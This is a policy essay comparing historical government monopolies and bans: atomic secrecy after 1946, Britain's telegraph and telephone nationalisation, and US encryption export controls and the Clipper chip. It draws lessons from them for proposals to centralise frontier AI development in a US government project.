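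The worst known lapse in control over enriched uranium, a scarce and costly metal, was in the accounting at a licensed company. In 1965 inspectors found that a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which belonged to the government and was enough for several bombs. Part of it had probably stuck to pipes or gone out with the waste. Some American officials suspected that the rest had reached Israel, but investigators never proved it.

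The ban on private ownership of nuclear fuel lasted 18 years with very little evasion, but a government that banned private AI development would have only some of the same advantages. Frontier training needs large, expensive sites, as nuclear fuel production did. However, a private AI model has many willing buyers, and several companies already know how to build one.

### The Soviet bomb

Some American policymakers believed that their country could keep its monopoly on atomic weapons indefinitely, according to Vermeer. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb, and an American air force unit detected the fallout over the Pacific a few days later.

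The 1946 Act could not have prevented the Soviet Union from building a bomb. It applied only to people under American jurisdiction, and the most damaging leaks had already happened. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Soviet scientists still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, and they would probably have succeeded without Fuchs.

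Little of the activity banned by the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took place in the United States, but other governments took it up, and the Act even encouraged one ally to build a bomb. It barred the Atomic Energy Commission from sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards existed, and its secrecy rules also covered weapons. Britain had been a partner in the wartime project but was now cut off from American help, so it decided in 1947 to make its own bomb and tested one in 1952. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964.

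Losing the monopoly also made the American programme more dangerous. The Commission's scientific advisers recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, but in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, Truman ordered the Commission to continue developing it. State ownership had removed commercial competition in the United States but had not reduced military competition between states.

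### A magazine and the hydrogen bomb

The 1954 Act kept the category of restricted data, and in 1979 the government used it to stop *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The reporter, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from published articles, interviews and tours of weapons factories, without access to secret documents. He wanted to show that little about the design was still secret.

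In *United States v. Progressive*, the government argued that *The Progressive* magazine's article contained restricted data even if every fact in it came from a public source. In March 1979 a federal judge, Robert Warren, forbade publication, although American courts almost never ban an article in advance. Warren accepted that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the constitutional right to free speech, but reasoned that wrongly ruling in its favour might help cause a nuclear war.

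The ban lasted about six months. While the magazine was appealing, a researcher found a report with similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, because officials had declassified it by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described much the same ideas in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper printed the letter in September, and the government dropped its case. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

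No higher court ever decided whether the government may treat a citizen's own deductions as born secret. In practice, the government could not keep the idea secret once amateurs were able to work it out.

The ban on information failed, but the consequences were mild because the controls on material held, so a reader who understood the design still had no plutonium, enriched uranium or factory. By contrast, someone who obtains leaked AI model weights has the finished product.

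### What secrecy cost other inventors

Secrecy may also do harm when it works, because inventors cannot build on ideas they never see. Gross (2022) measured this in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, using patents from the Second World War. Between 1940 and 1945 the US Patent Office ordered about 11,200 applicants, roughly one in 25, to keep their inventions secret. The orders covered radar, codes, synthetic rubber and much else. Applicants could not get a patent until officials lifted the order, and they faced prison for disclosing the invention.

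Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents because the government kept them secret after the war, so the results come from neighbouring technologies, not atomic energy itself.

Officials picked the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would mislead. To get round this, Gross used differences in how long the secrecy lasted. The government lifted nearly all the orders at once, on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years and one from June 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared the secret patents with ordinary ones from the same year and technical field, then checked whether the gap between them depended on the length of secrecy.

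Gross measured later invention by citations, the references in a new patent to earlier inventions that closely resemble it. Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for the comparison patents. Gross estimated that the 1945 patents received about 1.65 times as many citations. Across all firms, however, Gross found no clear effect on the chance of being cited.

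Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and the gap in citations then faded. Gross interprets this as a lost generation of follow-on inventions, though inventors eventually returned to these ideas. Patents that officials had reviewed for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, which makes it more likely that secrecy was responsible.

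Firms that had received many secrecy orders in a field were less likely to patent in it after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. The firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead, but Gross doubts this because large firms would have found that switch easier. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in du Pont's product catalogues in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 they were as common as terms from other patents.

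The secrecy achieved its purpose. New technical words from secret patents appeared in books and other patents no more often than other new words did until 1945, when their use jumped.

Atomic secrecy lasted much longer than these wartime orders, so it may have done more harm per invention. But few outsiders had the equipment to build on a reactor design, which would have limited the harm. Gross's finding about contractors fits the atomic case better. Firms that worked for the government could ask permission to share secret inventions, and their patents showed no measurable loss of citations. General Electric and Westinghouse ran laboratories for the Atomic Energy Commission and went on to dominate the American market for power reactors. They were already the country's largest makers of electrical equipment and might have dominated the market anyway, but they started with years of experience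 that the law had denied to their competitors.

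## The British state monopoly on the telegraph and telephone

By 1868, private companies in Britain had run telegraphs, which sent messages along wires as electric signals, for more than twenty years and at a good profit. The government bought them out and made competition illegal, whereas the American Congress had no private industry to buy out when it reserved atomic energy for the state. Within a decade, the British government had to decide what to do about the telephone.

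### The complaints against the telegraph companies

*The Telegraph Act, 1868* opens with the official case for the purchase, which was that telegraphs were insufficient, many districts had none, and the Post Office could provide a cheaper, wider and faster service. Chambers of commerce complained about high prices and mistakes in messages. The main companies had agreed their prices with each other, and many of their offices were on the edge of town. Newspapers disliked the companies because they gathered news as well as transmitting it, so a provincial paper had to print what they chose to send.

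The Post Office did have an advantage in small places. It already had a building and a clerk there, and the clerk could learn to send telegrams for a little extra pay, whereas a company would have had to open an office and hire someone. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, George Ward Hunt, made this argument in the House of Commons on 21 July 1868, according to Hansard. He added that company managers had admitted turning down extensions that might eventually have paid, because the cost would have reduced their dividends in the meantime.

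State ownership was still a departure from British habits, as the bill's sponsor in the House of Lords conceded. According to Hansard's report of 24 July 1868, he answered that the idea was not new and cited the founder of the largest telegraph company.

### Twenty years' profits

The government first offered the companies the money their shareholders had paid in, plus whatever an arbitrator awarded for future growth and for the compulsory sale. When the companies refused, it agreed to pay the main ones twenty times their net profits for the year to June 1868. The largest, the Electric and International, received £2,938,826, which implies a profit of about £147,000 that year. A smaller company also received the value of its ordinary shares and a reward for trying to introduce a flat charge of one shilling. Long-serving clerks received a pension for life if the Post Office did not offer them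 an equally good job.

Hunt thought the price generous but safe. At twenty times annual profits, the purchase would return 5 per cent a year, and the government could borrow at about 3.5 per cent. It would therefore make money as long as the profits lasted, and they had been growing by 10 per cent a year. But the government was buying the telegraphs to cut prices, so maintaining the profits also depended on many more people sending telegrams.

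George Goschen, an opposition MP who had sat on the committee examining the bill, thought the terms far too generous. Witnesses had valued the companies' physical assets at £2.2 million, and the state could have built its own network for less than £2 million. The companies' shares rose by 50 per cent once the government dropped arbitration. Goschen also argued that no business earning 15 per cent could keep rivals away for long, so it made no sense to pay for twenty years of those profits. The companies also knew about the sale before the end of June, when the year that set the price closed, so every pound they saved on maintenance until then would add twenty pounds to the price.

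The estimates kept rising.

| Date | Estimate or cost |
|---|---|
| Early 1868 | £4 million |
| July 1868 | £6 million at most |
| August 1869 | About £6.7 million |
| Stock the government eventually issued | £10.9 million |

The last figure comes from Grace's Guide's *Postal Telegraphs*, which describes the stock as compensation for the owners, but some of the money went to new lines. The comparison therefore exaggerates the overrun, though the state still committed nearly three times the sum first quoted to Parliament.

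Much of the excess came from payments to railway companies. Most telegraph wires ran beside railway lines under leases, and the state had to compensate the companies for giving up future rents. Officials left this compensation out of their first estimate. Hunt had included it by July 1868, but the amounts depended on arbitrators who had not yet begun work. History of Information's *The Electric Telegraph Company is Nationalized* therefore overstates the omission when it blames officials for leaving the compensation out of their estimates altogether. A government that bought out today's AI companies would also have to price uncertain future profits, on a far larger scale.

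### How the purchase led to a ban

The government did not at first intend to outlaw competition. Hunt told the Commons that the Post Office would keep its customers by charging little and adopting every new invention. The committee voted six to one against a legal monopoly, partly because it would remove "the stimulus which would otherwise prompt the Post Office to salutary action".

A year later, the *Telegraph Act 1869* gave the Postmaster General the "exclusive privilege" of transmitting telegrams within the United Kingdom. The stated reason was to protect public revenue. The state had agreed to pay the telegraph companies £5.7 million, which covered twenty years of profits, for a network that a newcomer could have copied for much less. A newcomer could also have served only the busiest routes, such as London to Liverpool, and undercut the Post Office, which charged the same price everywhere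 to pay for remote offices.

Anyone who violated the monopoly faced a fine of up to £5 for each telegram. A business could still run a private wire for its own affairs if no money changed hands, and the Postmaster General could license exceptions. The ban was easy to enforce because a telegraph company needs poles, wires and paying customers, which are hard to hide.

The Act exempted telegrams to and from other countries, so private companies continued to run undersea cables. Investors put some of their compensation into these cables, and British companies came to dominate the business.

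### More telegrams, at a loss

The Post Office took over in early 1870 and charged a shilling for twenty words to anywhere in the country. By Hunt's figures, 55 per cent of messages had already cost a shilling, so the change mainly helped people sending messages farther. The number of telegraph offices rose from about 2,900, most of them at railway stations, to more than 5,000 within a few years.

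People sent 6.8 million telegrams in 1869 and about 19 million in the year to March 1875. If traffic had kept growing at the 10 per cent a year it had under the private companies, it would have reached about 11 million. The trade boom of the early 1870s explains some of the difference, but cheaper telegrams and nearer offices probably explain much of it.

The telegraph scheme was a financial disappointment. Frank Scudamore, the Post Office official behind it, had forecast net revenue of £203,000 to £358,000 a year. Interest on £10.9 million of stock came to about £328,000 a year at 3 per cent, so even a result in the middle of his range would have left a loss. In 1873 Parliament learned that Scudamore had also spent more than £800,000 on new lines without its approval, partly with deposits from the Post Office's savings bank.

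History of Information attributes the losses to low prices and says the telegraph was never profitable under public ownership. The service came close around 1880, when receipts roughly covered running costs and interest. MPs then voted, against the government's advice, to halve the minimum charge to sixpence from 1885. Traffic rose from 33 million telegrams to 50 million in two years, and the losses returned. Newspapers, which had campaigned for the purchase, also sent their reports at rates well below cost.

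Webb (1910), in *Development of the Telephone in Europe*, objected that every telegram was "subsidised by the general body of taxpayers", most of whom rarely sent one. The state telegraph achieved the official aims of 1868, since it was cheaper and reached far more places, but it was not the safe investment that Hunt had promised.

### The court decides that a telephone is a telegraph

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, seven years after Parliament created the monopoly. By 1879 two companies were opening telephone exchanges in London, one using Bell's patents and the other Thomas Edison's. Each exchange connected its subscribers to one another. The government sued the Edison company for breaching the telegraph monopoly.

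The Act of 1869 defined a telegraph broadly enough to cover any device for sending messages by "electric signals". The company argued that a telephone was something new. In legal testimony of 20 January 1880, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, called it inconceivable that the monopoly covered such new instruments. Thomson had written a very general definition of the telegraph for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and swore that he had never meant it to include telephones.

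In *Attorney General v. Edison Telephone Company*, decided in December 1880, two judges ruled for the government, holding that Edison's telephone was a telegraph even though nobody had invented or contemplated it when Parliament passed the Acts, according to the law report quoted in Purple Motes' *classifying communications services*. The exemption for private wires did not apply because the company charged its subscribers. According to The Spectator, one of the judges, Sir James Stephen, said the wording would even cover electric signalling without a wire, if that were possible, about fifteen years before Guglielmo Marconi began sending radio signals.

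The Spectator reported a fear that inventors would lose their reward, but thought it exaggerated because the Post Office would pay a fair royalty for any real improvement. But it was the companies that ended up paying a royalty to the Post Office.

The ruling depended on how Parliament had defined the telegraph. The Act described what a telegraph does, so the monopoly covered any later device that did the same thing. If the Act had described particular instruments, the telephone would have fallen outside the monopoly and might have ruined the state's investment. Legislators banning private AI would face the same choice. A threshold based on the amount of computing would miss a new method that needed less of it. A definition based on what a system can do would cover the new method, but it could also give the state control of inventions that legislators had never discussed.

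### Licences, royalties and the takeover of 1912

The Post Office let the telephone companies keep operating under licences that ran until the end of 1911, in return for 10 per cent of their gross receipts. It also opened some exchanges of its own. A royalty on receipts is much heavier than one at the same rate on profits. A company that took in £100 and spent £80 would pay £10, which is half of its £20 profit.

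The first licences confined each telephone company to a limited area and barred it from connecting towns, which was the telegraph's main business. Henry Fawcett, the Postmaster General, lifted those limits in 1884, but the companies still could not accept or deliver written messages. They also had no legal right to lay wires under streets, so they hung them between rooftops with the owners' permission. In the 1890s the state bought the long-distance lines for about £460,000, leaving the companies with local calls.

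Critics accused the Post Office of holding back the telephone to protect its telegraph revenue. Its restrictions were tightest where the telephone competed most directly with the telegram, which fits the accusation well. The Post Office could answer that taxpayers had recently spent millions on the telegraph and would bear the loss if customers left. The telephone also faced obstacles other than the Post Office. The telephone companies merged in 1880 and held the key patents until about 1890, so they had little competition, and many local councils refused to let them dig up the streets.

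By the 1890s one firm, the National Telephone Company, ran nearly all the private exchanges. Parliament let towns set up rival exchanges from 1899, and six did. The Post Office opened its own London service soon afterwards, and in 1905 it agreed to buy the company when the company's licence ran out.

The terms were far harsher than in 1868. The state would pay for the company's equipment, minus an allowance for wear, but not for its future profits. The company claimed nearly £21 million and received about £12.5 million. On 1 January 1912 the Post Office took over its network and staff, and so controlled almost every telephone in the country.

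Licensing before purchase therefore saved the government from again paying for future profits. But a company that knows it will lose its business on a fixed date and be paid only the value of its worn equipment has little reason to invest in finding new customers in its last years.

### Telephones under state monopoly and competition

Other European countries took different approaches to the telephone, which allows a comparison. In *Ringing in the 20th Century*, a World Bank working paper, Wallsten (2001) tested whether countries with a state monopoly had fewer telephones per person, after adjusting for income. He used figures for countries around the world in 1913 and for European countries from 1892 to 1914. Where the data allowed, he also used fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between countries and changes that affected all of them in a given year.

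Wallsten found substantially fewer telephones per person and higher prices for long-distance calls under state monopolies than under private provision. Rural service was also worse, even though serving unprofitable areas was a standard argument for state ownership. Licences that allowed the state to take a firm's assets were also associated with fewer telephones and higher prices. Britain's licences were of this kind, since they had a fixed end date and gave the state a right of purchase.

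A later version of the study, *Returning to Victorian Competition, Ownership, and Regulation* (Wallsten 2005), found that a state's earlier involvement in the telegraph best predicted its control over telephones. Britain's path from one monopoly to the next was therefore typical. The result also makes it less likely that governments took over telephones mainly where private companies were failing, a pattern that would have made state monopolies look worse than they were.

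These are still correlations, and governments that ran their telegraphs may have differed in other ways that affected telephones, such as being more centralised. Fixed effects can remove such differences only by following countries whose policy changed, but Germany kept a state monopoly throughout the period. Local conditions also mattered. Purple Motes' *leaders in the early spread of telephone service* (2010) points out that telephones were especially useful in Stockholm, which is built on islands.

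The raw numbers are less clear-cut than the statistical result. The table uses counts from *Sweden*, a historical and statistical handbook. The Swedish rate is calculated from a total of 235,373 telephones shortly before or at the start of the First World War, and the other rates are for January 1913.

| Country | Arrangement | Telephones per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | State and private networks in competition | About 42 |
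| Switzerland | State monopoly | 23 |
| Germany | State monopoly | 19 |
| Great Britain | Licensed companies until 1912, with some state exchanges | 16 |
| France | State monopoly | 7 |

Two state monopolies were ahead of Britain, whose network had been mostly private until a year earlier. Britain was richer than Germany, so income does not explain the gap. The comparison suggests that private companies under restrictive licences could do as badly as a state monopoly, which is consistent with Wallsten's finding about licences.

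Sweden is the best evidence for state provision. In 1900 the state already owned about 52,000 of the country's 84,000 telephones, and Sweden had roughly eight times as many telephones per person as the European average. But the state's Telegraph Department had to compete for customers in Stockholm with a private company, which had earlier competed there with an American-owned firm. Sweden's state telephone service was a public option, whereas Britain's telegraph law gave the Post Office power over every competitor.

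A private monopoly could also be slow to spread the telephone. In 1893, when patents still protected the Bell company from competition, the United States had fewer telephones per person than Switzerland or New Zealand, where the state ran the service. The patents then expired and thousands of independent companies appeared. *Telecommunications Regulation in U.S. States* (Wallsten, 2007) cites earlier research showing that annual growth in the number of American telephones rose from 6.3 per cent to between 20 and 30 per cent, while prices fell by nearly half. By 1914 the United States had more than twice as many telephones per person as Sweden.

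Counts of telephones don't show one drawback of that competition. Rival networks usually did not connect with each other, so a shopkeeper might need two telephones to reach every customer, and both would be counted. Between about 1904 and 1914, more than half of Americans lived in places with two unconnected exchanges. A single network avoids this waste, and most countries eventually chose one run by the state.

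### The end of the British monopoly

The British monopoly lasted long after other countries' experience had cast doubt on it. Under the Act of 1869, telegraph revenue went to the Treasury, and Parliament voted money for expansion each year. The telephone service inherited similar controls, so until a reform in 1961, new exchanges had to compete with other public spending for funds. After the Second World War, hundreds of thousands of people were waiting for a telephone.

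Parliament moved telecommunications from the Post Office to a new state corporation, British Telecom, in 1981. In 1982 the government licensed a private competitor, and the inland telegram, for which Parliament had created the monopoly, was discontinued. In 1984 the government sold just over half of British Telecom to investors. Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office* gives the length of public ownership as 114 years.

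## Encryption and the American government's Clipper chip

The British Post Office could find an unlicensed telegraph company by its poles and wires. Encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, is much harder to police because people can copy it for almost nothing, as they can AI model weights. The American export controls and Clipper chip of the 1990s are only a partial example of a ban-and-build strategy, because private encryption stayed legal in the United States.

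### How governments lost their lead

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all advanced work on encryption. Their main practical problem was delivering keys, because the sender and the recipient needed the same secret key. Landau, in *The Conflict over Cryptography*, gives the example of Soviet embassies in the Second World War, which ran out of fresh keys and reused old ones, so American codebreakers could later read some of their messages.

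In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, suggested what is now called public-key encryption as a way round this problem. Each person has two linked keys, a public one that anyone can use to scramble a message to them and a private one that unscrambles it. Two people can therefore write to each other securely without first sharing a secret.

Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson added another in 1974. A tribute from the National Security Agency, GCHQ's American counterpart, titled *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, credits Ellis with the 1973 method. But the GCHQ paper *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* cites a note by Cocks dated November 1973. GCHQ kept all of this work secret until 1997.

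Secrecy did not preserve the lead. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, had the same idea independently and published it in 1976. A year later, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised a method called RSA, which The Aperiodical, a mathematics website, describes as essentially the one Cocks had found four years earlier. Spies had sped up the Soviet atomic bomb, but these researchers did not need stolen secrets, a factory or rare material.

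The NSA tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding encryption research. An NSA employee also warned an engineering society that a conference on the subject could break export law. According to Vermeer, bad press and congressional hearings followed, and in 1979 the agency began to discuss its concerns openly with academics. The two sides agreed on a limited review of research for security risks, and Vermeer credits this agreement with the early success of American controls.

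### What the export controls covered

American law classed encryption products as munitions, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad. Officials relaxed the rules in stages from 1983, and in 1992 they agreed to quickly approve exports of ordinary software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The government's own public standard, DES, used 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers at once.

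The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by an independent committee that had spoken to senior officials, found that the main purposes of these controls were to delay the spread of strong encryption around the world and to let the government see and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose some access to foreign communications in the long run.

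The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that most companies did not want to pay for separate domestic and export versions of a product, so the administration could use export rules to influence what Americans bought. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who fought the controls in court, wrote on the cr.yp.to blog (2024) that in the late 1990s 95 per cent of secure web connections could use only 512-bit RSA keys. Public keys must be much longer than ordinary encryption keys to be secure, and researchers broke a 512-bit RSA key in August 1999.

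Officials struggled to distinguish ideas about encryption from encryption products. In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked to export a textbook on encryption and a disk containing the programs printed in it. The State Department allowed the book but classed the disk as a weapon.

### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt phone calls with the DES cipher. The government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative and officials persuaded AT&T to switch (Blaze, 2011, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*). A government briefing from February 1993, published by the campaign group EPIC, describes a plan to buy 9,000 of AT&T's devices for about $1,000 each. The White House announced the new chip, called Clipper, that April.

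Clipper used 80-bit keys, which gave it about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES. But each chip also had its own permanent key, and under an arrangement called key escrow, the government kept a copy in two halves, one at the Commerce Department and one at the Treasury. At the start of a call, the chip sent its serial number and an encrypted copy of that call's key. Police with a court order could record the call, look up the serial number, collect both halves of the chip's key and use them to decrypt the conversation.

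Using Clipper was voluntary, even for federal agencies. The National Research Council reports that the administration hoped a good product would reduce demand for encryption that police could not read. The FBI wanted to go further and, according to *A Milestone in Encryption Control* (Jarvis and Martin, 2024), argued in a classified 1992 report for prohibiting encryption that did not allow police to read messages in real time.

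Clipper was deeply unpopular. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) found that only two of the 320 public comments on the proposal were favourable, and that 80 per cent of Americans opposed it in a March 1994 poll. Critics didn't trust the government with the keys, and they doubted that competent criminals would buy a telephone they knew the police could tap.

By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 of its encryption devices, in four models, only two of which contained the Clipper chip. If the government bought the 9,000 it had planned to, it accounted for at least 60 per cent of sales. Blaze recalls in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that most of the government's units stayed unopened in storage for more than ten years.

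### Why the government gave up on key escrow

Blaze worked at AT&T's own research laboratories, and in 1994 he found a flaw that let users keep the chip's strong encryption while blocking the government's access. The NSA had lent him the equipment and agreed to let him publish his results, which reached the front page of the New York Times.

Kehl and colleagues call the discovery Clipper's death blow. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed anyway, because it required an expensive chip for a job that software could soon do for almost nothing. The government also kept promoting key escrow for about three more years. From 1996 it proposed that private firms hold the keys, and it let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop such a system. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to work on it, though some may only have wanted the export licences.

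Jarvis and Martin asked 11 people involved in the dispute, including former officials, executives and campaigners, why the government gave up. Most of them pointed to the technology industry, which argued that foreigners would not buy products if American agencies held the keys. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow in 1997, and the European Commission rejected it that October. Stewart Baker, who had been the NSA's chief lawyer, said that nobody examined the industry's argument very closely. The interviews took place more than twenty years later, only a fifth of the people approached took part, and many of those had reputations to defend. But the industry's opposition fits the timing better than Blaze's discovery does.

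### Free software and free speech

Anyone who distrusted Clipper could use Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. The programmer Philip Zimmermann released it in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. American customs officers began investigating its export in 1993, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging anyone or explaining their decision.

PGP was also very hard to use, and few people used it. Former officials told Jarvis and Martin that they had worried much more about encryption in products from large companies. Those products were spreading too. In 1993, a survey by an American software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. The association wanted export controls lifted, but a presidential advisory committee reached a similar conclusion in 1998. It reported that American software firms were working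 with foreign suppliers who could add encryption that the Americans were not allowed to export, and that German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli companies had benefited.

As a graduate student, Bernstein noticed that the government restricted encryption but not hash functions, which check whether a file has changed. He wrote a short program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into an encryption method, and spent several years failing to get permission to publish it. In February 1995 he sued, arguing that the government's licensing rules violated his right to free speech.

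Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code, the form in which programmers write software, counts as speech. She later held that the export licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publication, partly because they set no deadline for decisions and allowed no appeal to a court. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999 but withdrew its decision so a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on whether they were constitutional. In April 2000 another appeals court also held that the Constitution protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

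An American law against publishing AI software would face the same free speech challenge. Model weights are harder to defend as speech, because a training process produces them and nobody can read them as an explanation of anything.

The lawsuits probably had little to do with the government's retreat on key escrow. Bruce McConnell, who helped lead the administration's committee on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that the cases never came up as important in policy briefings. But a former NSA technical director called the rulings the main cause of the retreat.

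### How the controls loosened

The National Research Council's committee published its report in 1996. The 13 of its 16 members who had security clearances concluded that the public could debate encryption policy properly without seeing classified information. The report's summary, available from the National Academies Press, recommended that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States. The committee thought widespread private use was inevitable, but it wanted the government to relax export controls gradually and keep some of them to "buy time" for the security agencies.

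Officials did roughly that over the next four years. In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials then raised the limits on key length in steps. The third row of the table draws on an account from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

| From | What American companies could export with little difficulty |
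|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit products, if the company promised to develop key recovery |
| Late 1998 | Keys of any length for foreign branches of American firms, and for health companies, insurers and online shops in many countries |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after one government review |

Landau describes the last step as a bargain. The NSA had found that even countries with little technical skill were adopting strong encryption, so it needed other ways to get their information. It agreed not to oppose relaxing controls on encryption, provided that they remained on custom-made systems and on sales to governments and telephone companies. In return, it received support for expanding its ability to break into foreign computers.

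### A failed policy or a successful delay

Kehl and colleagues see the policy as a failure whose controls only harmed American business and security. The government did not get the access to encrypted messages that it wanted, and foreign companies sold products that American companies could not sell.

The other reading is that the controls were useful because they delayed encryption. Landau writes that the NSA used them in the 1990s to slow the deployment of encryption, and that they also slowed its use inside the United States. If delay was one of the main aims, as the National Research Council concluded after talking to officials, the policy could succeed even though strong encryption eventually spread. Vermeer takes a position between these two, arguing that the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, but that determined users, who may have been the ones the agencies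 cared about most, could still get it.

There is good evidence that export controls delayed strong encryption, but it is less clear for how long. If Bernstein's figure is right, nearly all secure web connections were still weak more than twenty years after Diffie and Hellman's paper. Landau notes that encryption from sender to recipient reached a mass public only in 2016, when WhatsApp adopted it across its service, but export controls can't explain most of the years after 2000. PGP had been free since 1991 and most people still didn't use it, so much of the wait was for software that was easy to use. The controls probably delayed strong encryption in everyday products by several years rather than decades.

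Police wiretaps also kept working for years. According to Blaze, American investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and still got the evidence in all six. Once phones and messaging services began to encrypt by default, officials complained more about "going dark", their term for losing access to messages. Schneier on Security's *End-to-End Encryption and “Going Dark”* covered the dispute as recently as July 2026.

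The delay had lasting effects on security. Programmers had built the weak "export-grade" option into common standards, and many left it there after the law changed. Vermeer notes that it was still creating serious security holes in 2015, and that researchers found a related weakness in the radios of police and emergency services in 2023. The financial cost is harder to establish. In 1998 one research institute predicted that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, but the government lifted most of them less than two years later.

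### What carries over to AI

Investigators could not recall PGP once people had downloaded it, nor could they recall an open-weight AI model. GCHQ's experience shows that a secret government AI project could guard its discoveries perfectly and still lose its lead if outsiders were free to work on the same problem. If the state's AI gave officials access to users' conversations, foreign customers might reject it as they rejected key escrow.

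The most important difference between encryption and frontier AI is the hardware they require. Strong encryption ran on any personal computer, whereas Clipper required a special government chip, which was one reason it failed. Training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips, so a government that wants to stop private developers can try to restrict their access to chips, an option the NSA never had with encryption. It would have much less control over people who only run a model that someone else has trained.

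A well-designed encryption method can remain secure for decades, so a single release gave the public lasting value, whereas an AI model falls behind newer ones within a year or two. If a government stopped private companies from training new models, people could still use the copies already in circulation, but those copies would not improve much.

A delay like the one the NSA achieved may be worth less for AI. The agency listened to many people, so it benefited as long as most of them used weak encryption or none. With a dangerous AI model, the main worry is a few determined users, the kind of people the encryption export controls were least able to stop.

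## Proposals for a single government AI project

The American government had no central point from which to control encryption software, but it could plausibly control the chips that train frontier AI. Since 2024, several writers have predicted or recommended an American government project to build the most capable systems. They describe the project in much more detail than the restrictions on other developers, and only some of their plans combine a state project with a ban on private development.

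### What the American proposals would allow

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the future of AI. In one of them, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity.

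Aschenbrenner thought the government might form a joint venture with the companies and with cloud providers, and deal with them much as the Defense Department deals with Boeing. He did not think it would need to own the companies. The essay contains no explicit ban on outsiders, but every leading developer would be inside the project. The state would keep military uses for itself, and companies would pursue civilian uses only after the most dangerous period had passed. Orders would come through a government chain of command, and he suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials.

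Aschenbrenner argued that a private company probably could not protect its model weights from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. A single project could also use part of its lead over China to pause and fix safety problems, whereas competing companies would have to agree to pause together. But he was not confident that the government would be competent. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) likewise says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly infiltrated the leading American laboratories, and warns that setting up and securing a national project would not be easy.

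The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that advises Congress, took up the idea five months after Aschenbrenner's essay. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report. The report defines AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which many people would call superintelligence.

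Despite its name, the commission's programme has little in common with the wartime project. The commission wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it did not ask them to merge or stop their own work. It named nobody to run the programme, and Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted that it gave no specific funding plan. The commission also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in federal contracting, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. If chips were scarce, companies outside the programme might have to wait for them, but they would still be allowed to develop AI.

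Hastings-Woodhouse considers a much stricter scenario without saying whether it is desirable. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct the supply of chips and can oblige companies to accept government contracts. If the courts allowed both uses, a company could neither refuse to work for the project nor get enough compute to compete with it.

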